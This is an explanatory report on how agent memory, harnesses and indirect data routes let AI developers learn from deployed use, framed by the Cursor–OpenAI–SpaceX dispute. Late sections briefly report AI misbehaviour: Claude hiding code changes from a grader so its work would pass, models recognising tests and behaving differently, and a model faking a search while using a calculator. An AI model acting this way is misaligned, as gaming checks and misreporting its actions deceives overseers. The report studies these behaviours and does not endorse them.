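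SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the editor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI praised Cursor's team but did not trust the new owner to keep to OpenAI's terms. It pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated those terms. xAI had done so by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

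The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement brought the whole GPT-6 family to the editor, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement also strengthened the protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams, which suggests that the protections include technical controls as well as promises.

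OpenAI's models got fairly little use in Cursor. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who now works for SpaceX, put their share at about 5 per cent of user traffic, in a post quoted in *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (The Indian Express, 2026). He had an interest in playing down the dispute, but he was also in a position to know the figure. The dispute was at least as much about what SpaceX might learn from OpenAI's models as about the lost sales.

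### Terms that forbid training on outputs

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer much of a strong model's skill to a weaker one at low cost. For this reason, OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms contain a similar ban, and OpenAI describes xAI's terms as similar to its own.

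These bans, combined with the promises made to customers, can mean that nobody may train on a session. Suppose the programmer fixes the bug with an OpenAI model in Cursor, with Privacy Mode off. OpenAI may not train on the API requests unless the customer has agreed to share them. Cursor has the customer's permission, but OpenAI's terms bar Cursor from using the model's answers to train a competitor. Neither Composer nor any GPT model would then be trained on the most complete record of what OpenAI's model did well and the programmer's verdict on it.

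In practice, it is hard to tell what the ban covers. Once the programmer accepts the nine lines, they are part of the shop's code and may show no sign that a model wrote them. A company that trains on the shop's code next month will also train on those lines. It may also be unclear whether the ban covers the programmer's decision to delete a line, which is the user's own action but makes sense only alongside the model's output. The model's developer would have trouble detecting from outside that another company had trained on either the accepted lines or the deletions.

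An agent company can also learn from sessions without training a model. Cursor could give Claude different instructions for each half of its users, then adopt the instructions that led programmers to keep more of Claude's edits. Claude would then work better in Cursor with the same weights. Anthropic would receive the improved instructions in every request, but not the comparison that showed they were better.

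### Agents that developers sell themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid much of this division when they make both the agent and the model. Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, a consumer who leaves training on can supply a whole Claude Code session in sequence, including the original request, the files the agent read, its failed attempts, the test results and the programmer's corrections. OpenAI can get similar records from Codex on consumer plans, though a separate setting controls whether it can train on the full environment.

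Both kinds of agent can run in the same window. OpenAI suggested that Cursor users who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could install the Codex extension inside Cursor. The programmer would see the same files, but OpenAI's software would run the agent and collect its session under OpenAI's terms.

A session can also move the other way. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) describes commands in Grok Build's terminal tool that resume earlier sessions from Claude Code or Codex. The commands can do this because tools such as Claude Code save a copy of each session on the programmer's disk. A programmer could start the payment fix in Claude Code, run out of paid usage and finish it in Grok Build. SpaceX's agent would then have the earlier work as context, but Anthropic would not receive the rest of the session.

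No published figures show how agent use divides between developers' own products and those of other companies. Truell's 5 per cent is the share of Cursor's traffic that goes to OpenAI's models, so it does not show how much of OpenAI's agent use happens in Cursor. If Codex handled 19 times as much work as OpenAI's models do in Cursor, Cursor would account for a twentieth of the combined total, but if the two amounts were equal, it would account for half.

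IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), written before the reversal, predicted that the dispute would push models and agent software closer together. It argued that OpenAI was using access to its models as a competitive weapon and that this would strengthen Codex. The December agreement weakens that example, though Cursor's work on Composer and Grok still supports the prediction. If developers' own agents become more widely used, developers will receive more complete sessions, but they won't necessarily be able to train on more of them. For example, a large company that moves from Cursor to Claude Code on a business plan still keeps its sessions out of Anthropic's training by default.

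### Open-source agents with local memory

The shop could also use an open-source agent, whose code anyone can run and change. Its makers receive no data unless they have built in reporting. Continue, for example, originally sent its makers no human feedback. If the shop connects such an agent to Claude, Anthropic gets the API requests, but the record of accepted edits and the notes file stay on the shop's computers.

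Different models can use the same notes file. Suppose Claude spends three months adding lines about the shop's code, and the shop then switches to an OpenAI model to save money. The new model can read the file on its first day and start the right database script before it runs the tests. The usual bans on training competitors would not obviously prevent this, because reading notes does not change a model's weights. OpenAI would process the notes as part of each request without having seen the failures that led to them, and Anthropic would no longer receive the notes.

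## How much a model gains after release without retraining

Notes passed from one model to another matter only if they improve the work. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues asked how much people could improve a model after training. The cleanest way to measure this is to run the same model twice on the same tasks, changing only its memory, instructions, tools or scaffold. The results range from small losses to a gain of 37 percentage points.

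A second run is essential when an agent learns as it goes, since its scores might rise over a series of tasks only because the later ones are easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends giving a matching task to a copy of the agent without its accumulated experience and comparing the results.

### What a higher score can mean

Suppose the bank gives its payment-matching agent a memory, and the share of payments it matches correctly rises from 80 to 90 per cent. The agent might have gained a new ability, such as untangling split payments that the model could never work out before, however often it tried. It might instead be using an ability it already had more reliably. Perhaps the model could always untangle split payments but kept losing its place in long lists, and the agent now uses its notes to keep track. Or the agent might have learned something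 local, such as that one large customer rounds its totals.

The developer has the same weights as the bank's agent, so its own tests could uncover a poorly used ability. It could not learn how the customer rounds figures, but that fact would be useless at another bank. A new ability would matter most to the argument about a sharp left turn, because the agent could use it elsewhere and the developer might never have tested for it.

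If the model sometimes succeeds without its notes over repeated attempts, a higher success rate with them probably reflects better access to an ability it already had. If the gain disappears when the agent moves to another bank, it probably came from knowledge specific to the first bank.

### How an agent learns from its own attempts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory that an agent fills with lessons from its own successes and failures. For example, the agent's first task might be to find the date of a customer's first order in an online shop. The agent opens the account page, which shows only recent orders, and reports the oldest date there. A model then reads the transcript and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without knowing the right answer. If it decides that the attempt failed, it writes a lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and an explanation.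 The lesson might be to open the full order history before naming the first order. The software then adds the lesson to the memory.

The next task is to work out how much the same customer spent in March. The software turns the request into an embedding, finds the most similar earlier tasks, and copies their lessons into the agent's standing instructions. The agent now goes straight to the full order history. When it finishes, the model judges this attempt too, and any new lessons go into the store.

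The researchers used WebArena, a test set built from working copies of websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5 per cent of the tasks without memory and 48.8 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent. Flash also took fewer actions per task, 8.3 with memory and 9.7 without, but that count excludes the extra work of judging attempts and writing lessons. When Flash made five attempts at each task and compared them before writing its lessons, it completed 51.8 per cent of them.

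Each task was new to the agent, but many tasks used the same websites, so some of the gain probably came from learning how those sites work. Lessons helped much less in unfamiliar domains. On the cross-domain tasks in Mind2Web, another test set, the share Flash completed without a wrong step rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent.

The judge's mistakes can also teach the agent wrong lessons. If the judge had accepted the wrong date in the first task, the agent might have stored the advice that the account page lists every order. The judge was right only 72.7 per cent of the time on the shopping tasks, but when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, the agent's success rate hardly changed. Learning from failures as well as successes raised Flash's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent.

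### Longer notes and missing feedback

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a larger gain with longer, more detailed notes. Their main test set, AppWorld, asks an agent to write code that operates simulated apps, such as email and a file system. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 per cent across four measures with the benchmark's standard agent software, and 59.5 per cent when it could add to its notes during the test. The higher score was about the same as that of the best system on the public leaderboard at the time. The agent attempted each test task before learning from it, but it had first practised on separate training tasks. It averaged 56.1 per cent when it started with empty notes.

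In this method, known as ACE, the same model attempts the task, looks for lessons in the transcript, and writes them down as short, separate entries. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped or misled the model. Ordinary software merges new entries into the notes and removes duplicates.

The entries are separate because a model that rewrites all its notes at once can lose most of their content. Zhang and colleagues saw this with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without notes.

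An agent also needs to find out whether its work was right. AppWorld reports when the agent's code fails, so the agent can learn there without seeing correct answers. Labelling figures in company accounts, which FiNER tests, gives no such signal. ACE raised accuracy on FiNER from 70.7 to 76.7 per cent when it could learn from the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3 per cent when it could not. Customers may therefore be better placed than developers to teach an agent, because a bank, for example, eventually learns which payments its agent matched wrongly.

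Keeping such notes is cheap. Learning from the FiNER tasks cost $2.90 and took about an hour and a half with ACE, compared with $17.70 and 18 hours with Dynamic Cheatsheet. A successor to ACE, described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also lets an agent improve the procedure it uses to build its notes. In training, it reached higher accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many practice attempts. Its notes also lost less of their value when moved from a strong model to a weaker one.

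### Instructions written by experts

People can write Skills for an agent. A Skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples, which the agent can open when it seems relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million Skills in public collections and other inventories. They tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without Skills that people had chosen for each task.

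The average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the open-source agent OpenHands, rose from 51.5 to 67.3 per cent. It thereby closed about a third of the distance to a perfect score, since

(67.3 − 51.5) ÷ (100 − 51.5) ≈ 0.33

Skills helped most in natural science, where they added 28.8 points on average. They added only 11.6 points in software engineering, where models have already learned more in training.

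These averages probably overstate what a company would gain by installing some Skills. Li and colleagues rejected tasks for the test set if Skills made no measurable difference on them, and they gave each agent Skills that suited its task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which introduces a new test, points out that agents in real use choose from whatever library is installed and often carry memories of earlier work. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) used the current 87 tasks of SkillsBench. An earlier project used 86 tasks, but the two sets shared only 79, and some of those had changed.

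Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some prescribed a long procedure where a simple one would have worked. Others led the agent away from a better method it would have used by default, or had it use a program it could not debug. The most comprehensive skills added only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for skills of standard length.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own Skills before starting each task. All three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no Skills. Sometimes the agent never opened what it had written, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but stated with confidence. The agents wrote them before they had any experience of the task, so this result does not contradict the gains from ReasoningBank. It suggests that much of the benefit of expert Skills comes from the experts' knowledge.

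### Small and missing gains in coding

Coding agents have gained much less from memories of earlier work. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 99 real bugs to fix and a store of 300 solved cases, which included a related case for nearly every bug. Their software summarizes each old transcript in about 270 tokens, covering where the fault was, what caused it, and how the agent fixed it and checked the fix. If the agent then fails one of its own tests, it can look once at the edits from the old case.

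Over three runs, the agent fixed 27.6 per cent of the bugs with this memory and 24.9 per cent without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Of 297 paired attempts, 20 succeeded only with memory and 12 only without it. The clearer benefit was a 17 per cent fall in cost.

Better retrieval wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers gave the agent an ordinary summary of the correct related case, it fixed 23 bugs, the same number as it fixed without memory in that run. Giving it the full transcript instead raised the number to 24 and the cost by 70 per cent. The agent mentioned only about a quarter of the file and function names in the transcript, so most of the transcript may have been a distraction.

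Memory seemed to make the strongest models worse at fixing bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 47.5 per cent of the bugs without memory and 39.4 per cent with it. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest that an old solution can displace a model's own reasoning when that reasoning would have found the bug. They ran this comparison only once per model, but the two strongest models fixed fewer bugs with every form of memory tested.

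Single runs are weak evidence because agents are inconsistent. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave a small Gemma 4 model 98 coding tasks and found no measurable benefit from reminding it of its latest finding. When he simply repeated a task, the outcome changed about one time in five. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between two identical runs has a standard deviation of

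√(98 × 0.2) ≈ 4.4 tasks

so a gap of up to nine tasks, or about nine percentage points, could easily be chance. Several of the published gains from agent memory are smaller than that, though some come from larger test sets or repeated runs.

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains and losses from memory separately. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in Claude Code, worked through earlier tasks from a software project, then attempted a new task from the same project with its memory frozen. The 133 new tasks were ones the model had failed without memory in at least two of three earlier runs. In fresh runs, it solved 35.3 per cent of them without memory and 40.4 per cent with A-Mem, one of the memory systems tested. A-Mem turned failure into success in 11.4 per cent of cases and success into failure in 6.3 per cent, for a net gain of 5.1 points. The losses came mainly from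 agents that reused an old lesson without checking whether it still applied.

The same experiment shows how easily a tool can produce a misleading gain. With unrestricted web access, the agent solved 93 per cent of the full set of 344 tasks, even without memory. When the researchers blocked the sites where it could look up the original fixes, it solved 73 per cent. The agent gained the extra 20 points largely by finding the answers online.

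A good lesson can do harm if the agent retrieves it for the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a rule for repairing answers improved results when the software retrieved it only for the kind of task it came from, but worsened them when the software retrieved it for every task. In the online shop, advice to stop duplicate payments might help with the payment button but break a page where customers reorder on purpose.

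Some agents need little memory because their work is already in files they can reread. *MemGym* (2026) tested summaries that replace the older parts of a long session. The summaries left Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding score unchanged, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 8.7 points on long-dialogue tasks. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared memory systems with agents that search the full record of a long conversation. It concludes that a strong model needs less designed memory and better search tools, though it tested only one conversation.

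### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

The largest gain came from software that helped a model remember what it was doing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, the software that connects the model to the benchmark's games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded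 175,000 characters.

OpenAI replaced this with the settings it uses in its own products. These settings keep the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarise the history when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, adopted a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra in September. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the context management designed by the model's developer. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on games outside the public set, at six levels of reasoning effort.

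| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
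| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra did far better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management, than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Its best run also cost less. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were more than three times as fast.

The choice of harness also distorted comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

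The extra 37 points are best understood as better access to an existing ability. Astra had the same weights in both harnesses and could already work out the rules of a game, but it lost part of its reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI had built its context management before the test, trains its models to work with retained reasoning, and uses these features in ChatGPT and Codex. It could measure the gain without seeing any customer transcripts. A developer can therefore fully see a large gain made at deployment. ARC Prize saw less than OpenAI did, because it could not read the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserved.

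Outsiders can also add to the harness. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, software that lets a model write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrol movements. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes another harness that keeps notes on each game from one run to the next. This harness reached the top score on the public games, but nobody had tested it on others. Notes on a familiar game are local knowledge, much like the coding agent's note about the database script.

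Some agents rewrite their own scaffolds. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code to produce new versions of itself. It keeps an archive of these versions, and a new one can branch off from any of them. The researchers fixed the rules for choosing which versions to build on, and the agent cannot change them. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. A company could run either kind of system on its own computers, and the improved scaffold would remain there as ordinary software.

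### Which gains look like new abilities

Most of the measured gains look like local knowledge or better access. The table's last column is a judgement based on how each experiment worked, because no experiment measured the three kinds of gain separately.

| Experiment | Model | Score without the addition | Score with it | Were the test tasks new? | Likeliest source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
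| Lessons on websites, Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | Yes, but on familiar sites | Local knowledge and better access |
| Detailed notes on apps, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.5% | Yes, but in familiar apps | Local knowledge and better access |
| Expert Skills, Li and colleagues | 18 combinations | 33.9% | 50.5% | Yes, with Skills for that kind of task | Expert knowledge, perhaps some new abilities |
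| Old bug fixes, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.9% | 27.6% | Yes, but in familiar projects | No clear gain |
| Project memory, Chen, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.3% | 40.4% | Yes, but in familiar projects | Mostly better access |
| OpenAI's context management, ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Yes | Better access |

Chen, Liu and colleagues chose coding tasks that the model usually failed, yet it solved more than a third of them in fresh runs without memory. The model may therefore already have been able to solve many of the tasks that memory seemed to help with. MemGym's summaries did not help the model solve any coding task that it could not solve without them.

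The best candidate for a new ability gained without retraining comes from SkillsBench. On a task about detecting network intrusions, every attempt without Skills failed, while 81.5 per cent of attempts with them succeeded. But Li and colleagues found that, in the tasks where Skills helped most, the Skills often supplied working scripts with tested settings or explained the file format that the automatic checker required. A model that runs an expert's script can do something it could not do before, even if it has learned little that it could use on other tasks. Anyone with the same Skill, including the developer, could test for that ability.

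These experiments cover fairly short periods, so they don't rule out an agent developing a new ability over months of work. They also don't show how well agents learn from notes compared with training. *Continual-ARC* finds that researchers have not yet compared memory with updating a model's weights on recurring tasks, which make up much of office work.

### Agents in real organisations

The closest thing to field evidence comes from GitHub, where many companies store their code. Its Copilot agents write code, review it and share what they learn about a project. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a reviewing agent that detects how a team names its log files and saves the rule for the coding agent to follow later. Each memory cites the code that supports it, and an agent checks those citations before relying on the memory. This protects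 against outdated lessons like those that misled agents in MemDev-Bench.

Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports that, in GitHub's own test on live work, programmers accepted 90 per cent of the code changes the Copilot agent proposed with memory and 83 per cent of those it proposed without it. Positive feedback on its code reviews rose by 2 per cent. GitHub described both differences as statistically significant.

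The seven-point gain is larger than those in the coding experiments with REM and MemDev-Bench. One possible reason is that human reviewers reject code that ignores a team's habits, while an automatic test checks only whether the code works. If so, a memory of how the team names its files would help code pass review without improving a benchmark score. This knowledge would be specific to the team, and GitHub lets agents use a memory only in the project it came from.

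GitHub's comparison shows that memory helped on average, but not whether agents with memory kept improving from week to week. The system also limits how much they can accumulate, because a memory expires after 28 days unless an agent finds it useful and saves it again (GitHub, 2026).

No published study appears to have followed agents in a real organisation for weeks or months to measure whether their gains grow. To separate learning from other changes, a company would have to run two copies of an agent on similar work and regularly clear the memory of one. It would also have to keep the model and the scaffold the same throughout, although many companies switch to a better model within months. *Learning on the Job* (2026) examines whether the feedback an agent gets in ordinary operation is enough for it to learn from, a narrower question that such a trial would also face. It uses a benchmark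 that marks answers by fixed rules, whereas a bank may not discover a wrongly matched payment until a customer complains.

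## Indirect ways that lessons from unseen use reach training

A bank that keeps its agent's sessions private can still influence later models, though each indirect route loses some of the information in those sessions. The bank might share a few sessions, or an employee might report a bug. The developer might also buy similar records elsewhere, or build a simulation of the bank's work and train a model in it.

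### Customers who choose to share

Since December 2024, OpenAI has offered some API customers free use in return for sharing their prompts and answers. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* gives the current daily limits as 1 million free tokens on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that for customers in the lower usage tiers. Only an organisation's owner can turn sharing on.

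A customer can also share its fine-tuning data and its evaluations, the tests it uses to check whether a model does the job. OpenAI runs shared evaluations for free up to seven times a week. An evaluation may be more useful than a transcript. Suppose the online shop has a test that checks whether a payment fix still lets customers order the same item twice. OpenAI would learn from the test what the shop counts as a good fix, which the original session did not show.

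Anthropic has a narrower equivalent. Its *About the Development Partner Program* limits sharing to Claude Code sessions that run through Anthropic's own API, so a company that buys Claude through Bedrock cannot take part. Once an administrator enrols the whole organisation, Anthropic may keep the sessions for up to two years and train on them.

Both companies exclude customers with zero data retention. OpenAI also does not let Enterprise customers share inputs and outputs, and it tells participants to leave out confidential information. The bank is therefore unlikely to join, and the volunteers are probably mostly smaller companies with less sensitive work. Neither company gives the number of participants in its description of its programme.

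### Feedback and bug reports

A programmer who types "/feedback" in Claude Code sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Claude Opus 5 for the European market, lists chats and coding sessions that users sent with feedback or bug reports among the user data Anthropic trained the model on.

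An agent loads its notes at the start of a session, so a bug report presumably includes them. One report from the shop could give Anthropic three months of notes, but not the sessions they came from.

Most feedback is about failures, so developers can use it to find unusual faults but rarely learn about improvements from it. A bank, for example, is unlikely to file a bug report because its agent now matches payments faster. Claude Code's feedback command is also off by default when it runs through Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Foundry, where many of the sessions would come from businesses.

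### Staff use

Anthropic may also train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models, according to the same disclosure. These sessions can provide better evidence of how well the model did than a customer's sessions, because the developer owns the code, runs the tests and can see which changes its engineers later undid. The developer also doesn't need permission from anyone outside the company to use the data.

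The drawback is that an AI company's staff do a limited range of work. Their sessions can teach a model a lot about software and research. The company's finance department might also use an agent to match payments, but the company has no hospital wards or classrooms.

### Bought data and contractors' work

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists data from third-party partnerships among the company's training sources, and material its own researchers provide or generate. Anthropic buys datasets, including non-public ones from businesses. Its disclosure for Opus 5 describes private third-party datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes an earlier document in which Anthropic also named data-labelling services and paid contractors.

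Data that developers buy or pay contractors to produce could fill some of the gaps left by business contracts. A company might sell several years of support tickets and a record of which ones its staff resolved. A contractor who used to work in a bank could write out how to match one payment to several invoices, then grade a model's attempts. But records from before a company used agents show how people did the work, not what agents later learned from doing it. Developers describe the data they buy too generally to show whether any of it includes agents' sessions.

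### Simulated workplaces

A simulated workplace imitates a working environment, gives an agent tasks, and grades the results automatically. The developer runs the agent through the tasks many times and uses the grades for reinforcement learning. For the payment bug, engineers could build a small online shop that charges customers twice, give the agent access to its code, and score each repair with tests.

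Developers can turn a small amount of information about unseen use into a large amount of training by building it into a simulated environment. A single complaint that agents' payment fixes block repeat orders is too little to train on directly, but an engineer can use it to add a test for repeat orders to a simulated shop, where the model can practise thousands of times. The developer still needs to hear about the problem first and has to guess at whatever the complaint left out.

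An agent can also learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the work. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes training exercises in which Claude hid code changes from the automatic grader so that its work would pass.

Models can often tell a test from real work, and may behave differently when they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether recorded sessions were evaluations or ordinary use. It labelled about 99 to 100 per cent of sessions from standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a telltale name.

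The same researchers, who work at OpenAI, made simulated agent work much more convincing. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex and had a new model redo the last part of each. A second model made up the results of the new model's tool calls, so that the new model could not damage any live system. A third model then compared the real and simulated endings and tried to pick the real one. When the second model had no extra help, the third mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. With help, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

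The help consisted of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. OpenAI had all of this because its own employees had done the work. For the bank's payment system, OpenAI would have none of these things unless the bank provided them. Williams and colleagues used the simulations to test models rather than train them, but a developer that wanted equally realistic training exercises would face the same problem.

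### Public code, Skills and text written by agents

People who use agents in private publish some of the results. The shop's programmer might put the payment code on GitHub, share a Skill on preventing double charges, or release the scaffold that ran the agent. Until July 2026, Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, gathered web content for Opus 5, including open-source software and technical documentation. Anthropic also used public datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. ClaudeBot does not access password-protected pages, so it would not collect the bank's internal instructions.

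When a programmer sends feedback from Claude Code, the tool can also create a public bug report on GitHub. Anthropic's competitors can read that report even though they can't see the session.

Public code sometimes records an outcome that no transcript contains. If the shop's code is public and a dataset keeps its history, a developer can see that the programmer's colleagues removed the fix. The developer can't see the agent's failed attempts, and may not be able to tell that an agent wrote the fix. A Skill likewise contains its author's conclusions without the work that led to them. Li and colleagues found that some Skills make agents worse at a task.

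Web pages and public code written by agents have presumably entered the same collections, but Anthropic's disclosure does not separate them from human work. Training a model to copy them indiscriminately could make it worse, as copying logged answers did in the experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

### Analysing chats without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for each conversation in a sample. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each cluster.

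If thousands of people had asked Claude to repair payment code, the researcher might see a cluster called "fixing duplicate charges in online shops" and its share of the sample. This could prompt the developer to build the simulated shop, but the researcher would not see how any agent solved the problem.

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies with the system for the first time (Anthropic, 2026). Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 chats, and METR studied a similar number of Claude Code sessions. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave the AI work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggested that newer models save users more time.

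According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), these studies included no traffic from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and included Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had allowed training. The studies therefore covered use that Anthropic could already see, much of which it could already train on.

The system also leaves out rare events to protect privacy. It drops any cluster with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. If agents at three shops made the same strange mistake, the analysis would probably miss it.

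Claude's descriptions can also be wrong, because it answers whatever it is asked. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault even where there was none worth mentioning. Anthropic removed the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because the question's wording had probably produced misleading clusters. Outside researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic.

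### Federated learning and differential privacy

Two methods could, in principle, let a developer train on private text without collecting it. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own computer and sends back only the changes to the weights, which the developer averages. Those changes can still reveal something about the text. Differential privacy limits this by capping each participant's influence and adding random noise. Formally, for any two datasets that differ by one participant, and any set of possible results, the method must satisfy

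P(result with the participant) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the participant) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, one participant can make a result at most about 11 per cent more likely. The same limit makes it hard for a model to learn something that only one bank has discovered. Google has used both methods to train word prediction in its phone keyboard, a far smaller model than a leading chatbot. For a closed chat model, ordinary federated learning has the further difficulty that the developer would have to give customers a copy of the weights. Anthropic's disclosure for Opus 5 mentions neither method, though it is mainly a list of data sources and does not settle whether any leading developer trains chat models this way.

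### Whether recorded conversations predict real use

A developer could make up for missing transcripts if the use it can see were a good guide to the rest. The main experiment by Williams and colleagues tests part of this. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later compared the forecast with real conversations.

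The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex.

In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method's forecasts got the direction right 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, got it right 7 times.

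Predicting the exact rate was harder. In 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the method came closer than a guess that nothing would change, but it was no better overall on the score the researchers chose in advance. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

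These forecasts used some ChatGPT users' conversations to predict what would happen with other ChatGPT users, so they don't show whether consumer chats predict what happens in a bank. In a closer test, the researchers made forecasts from WildChat, a set of conversations people contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using a free service. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. For ordinary chat, conversations from a different group of people gave rough but useful forecasts.

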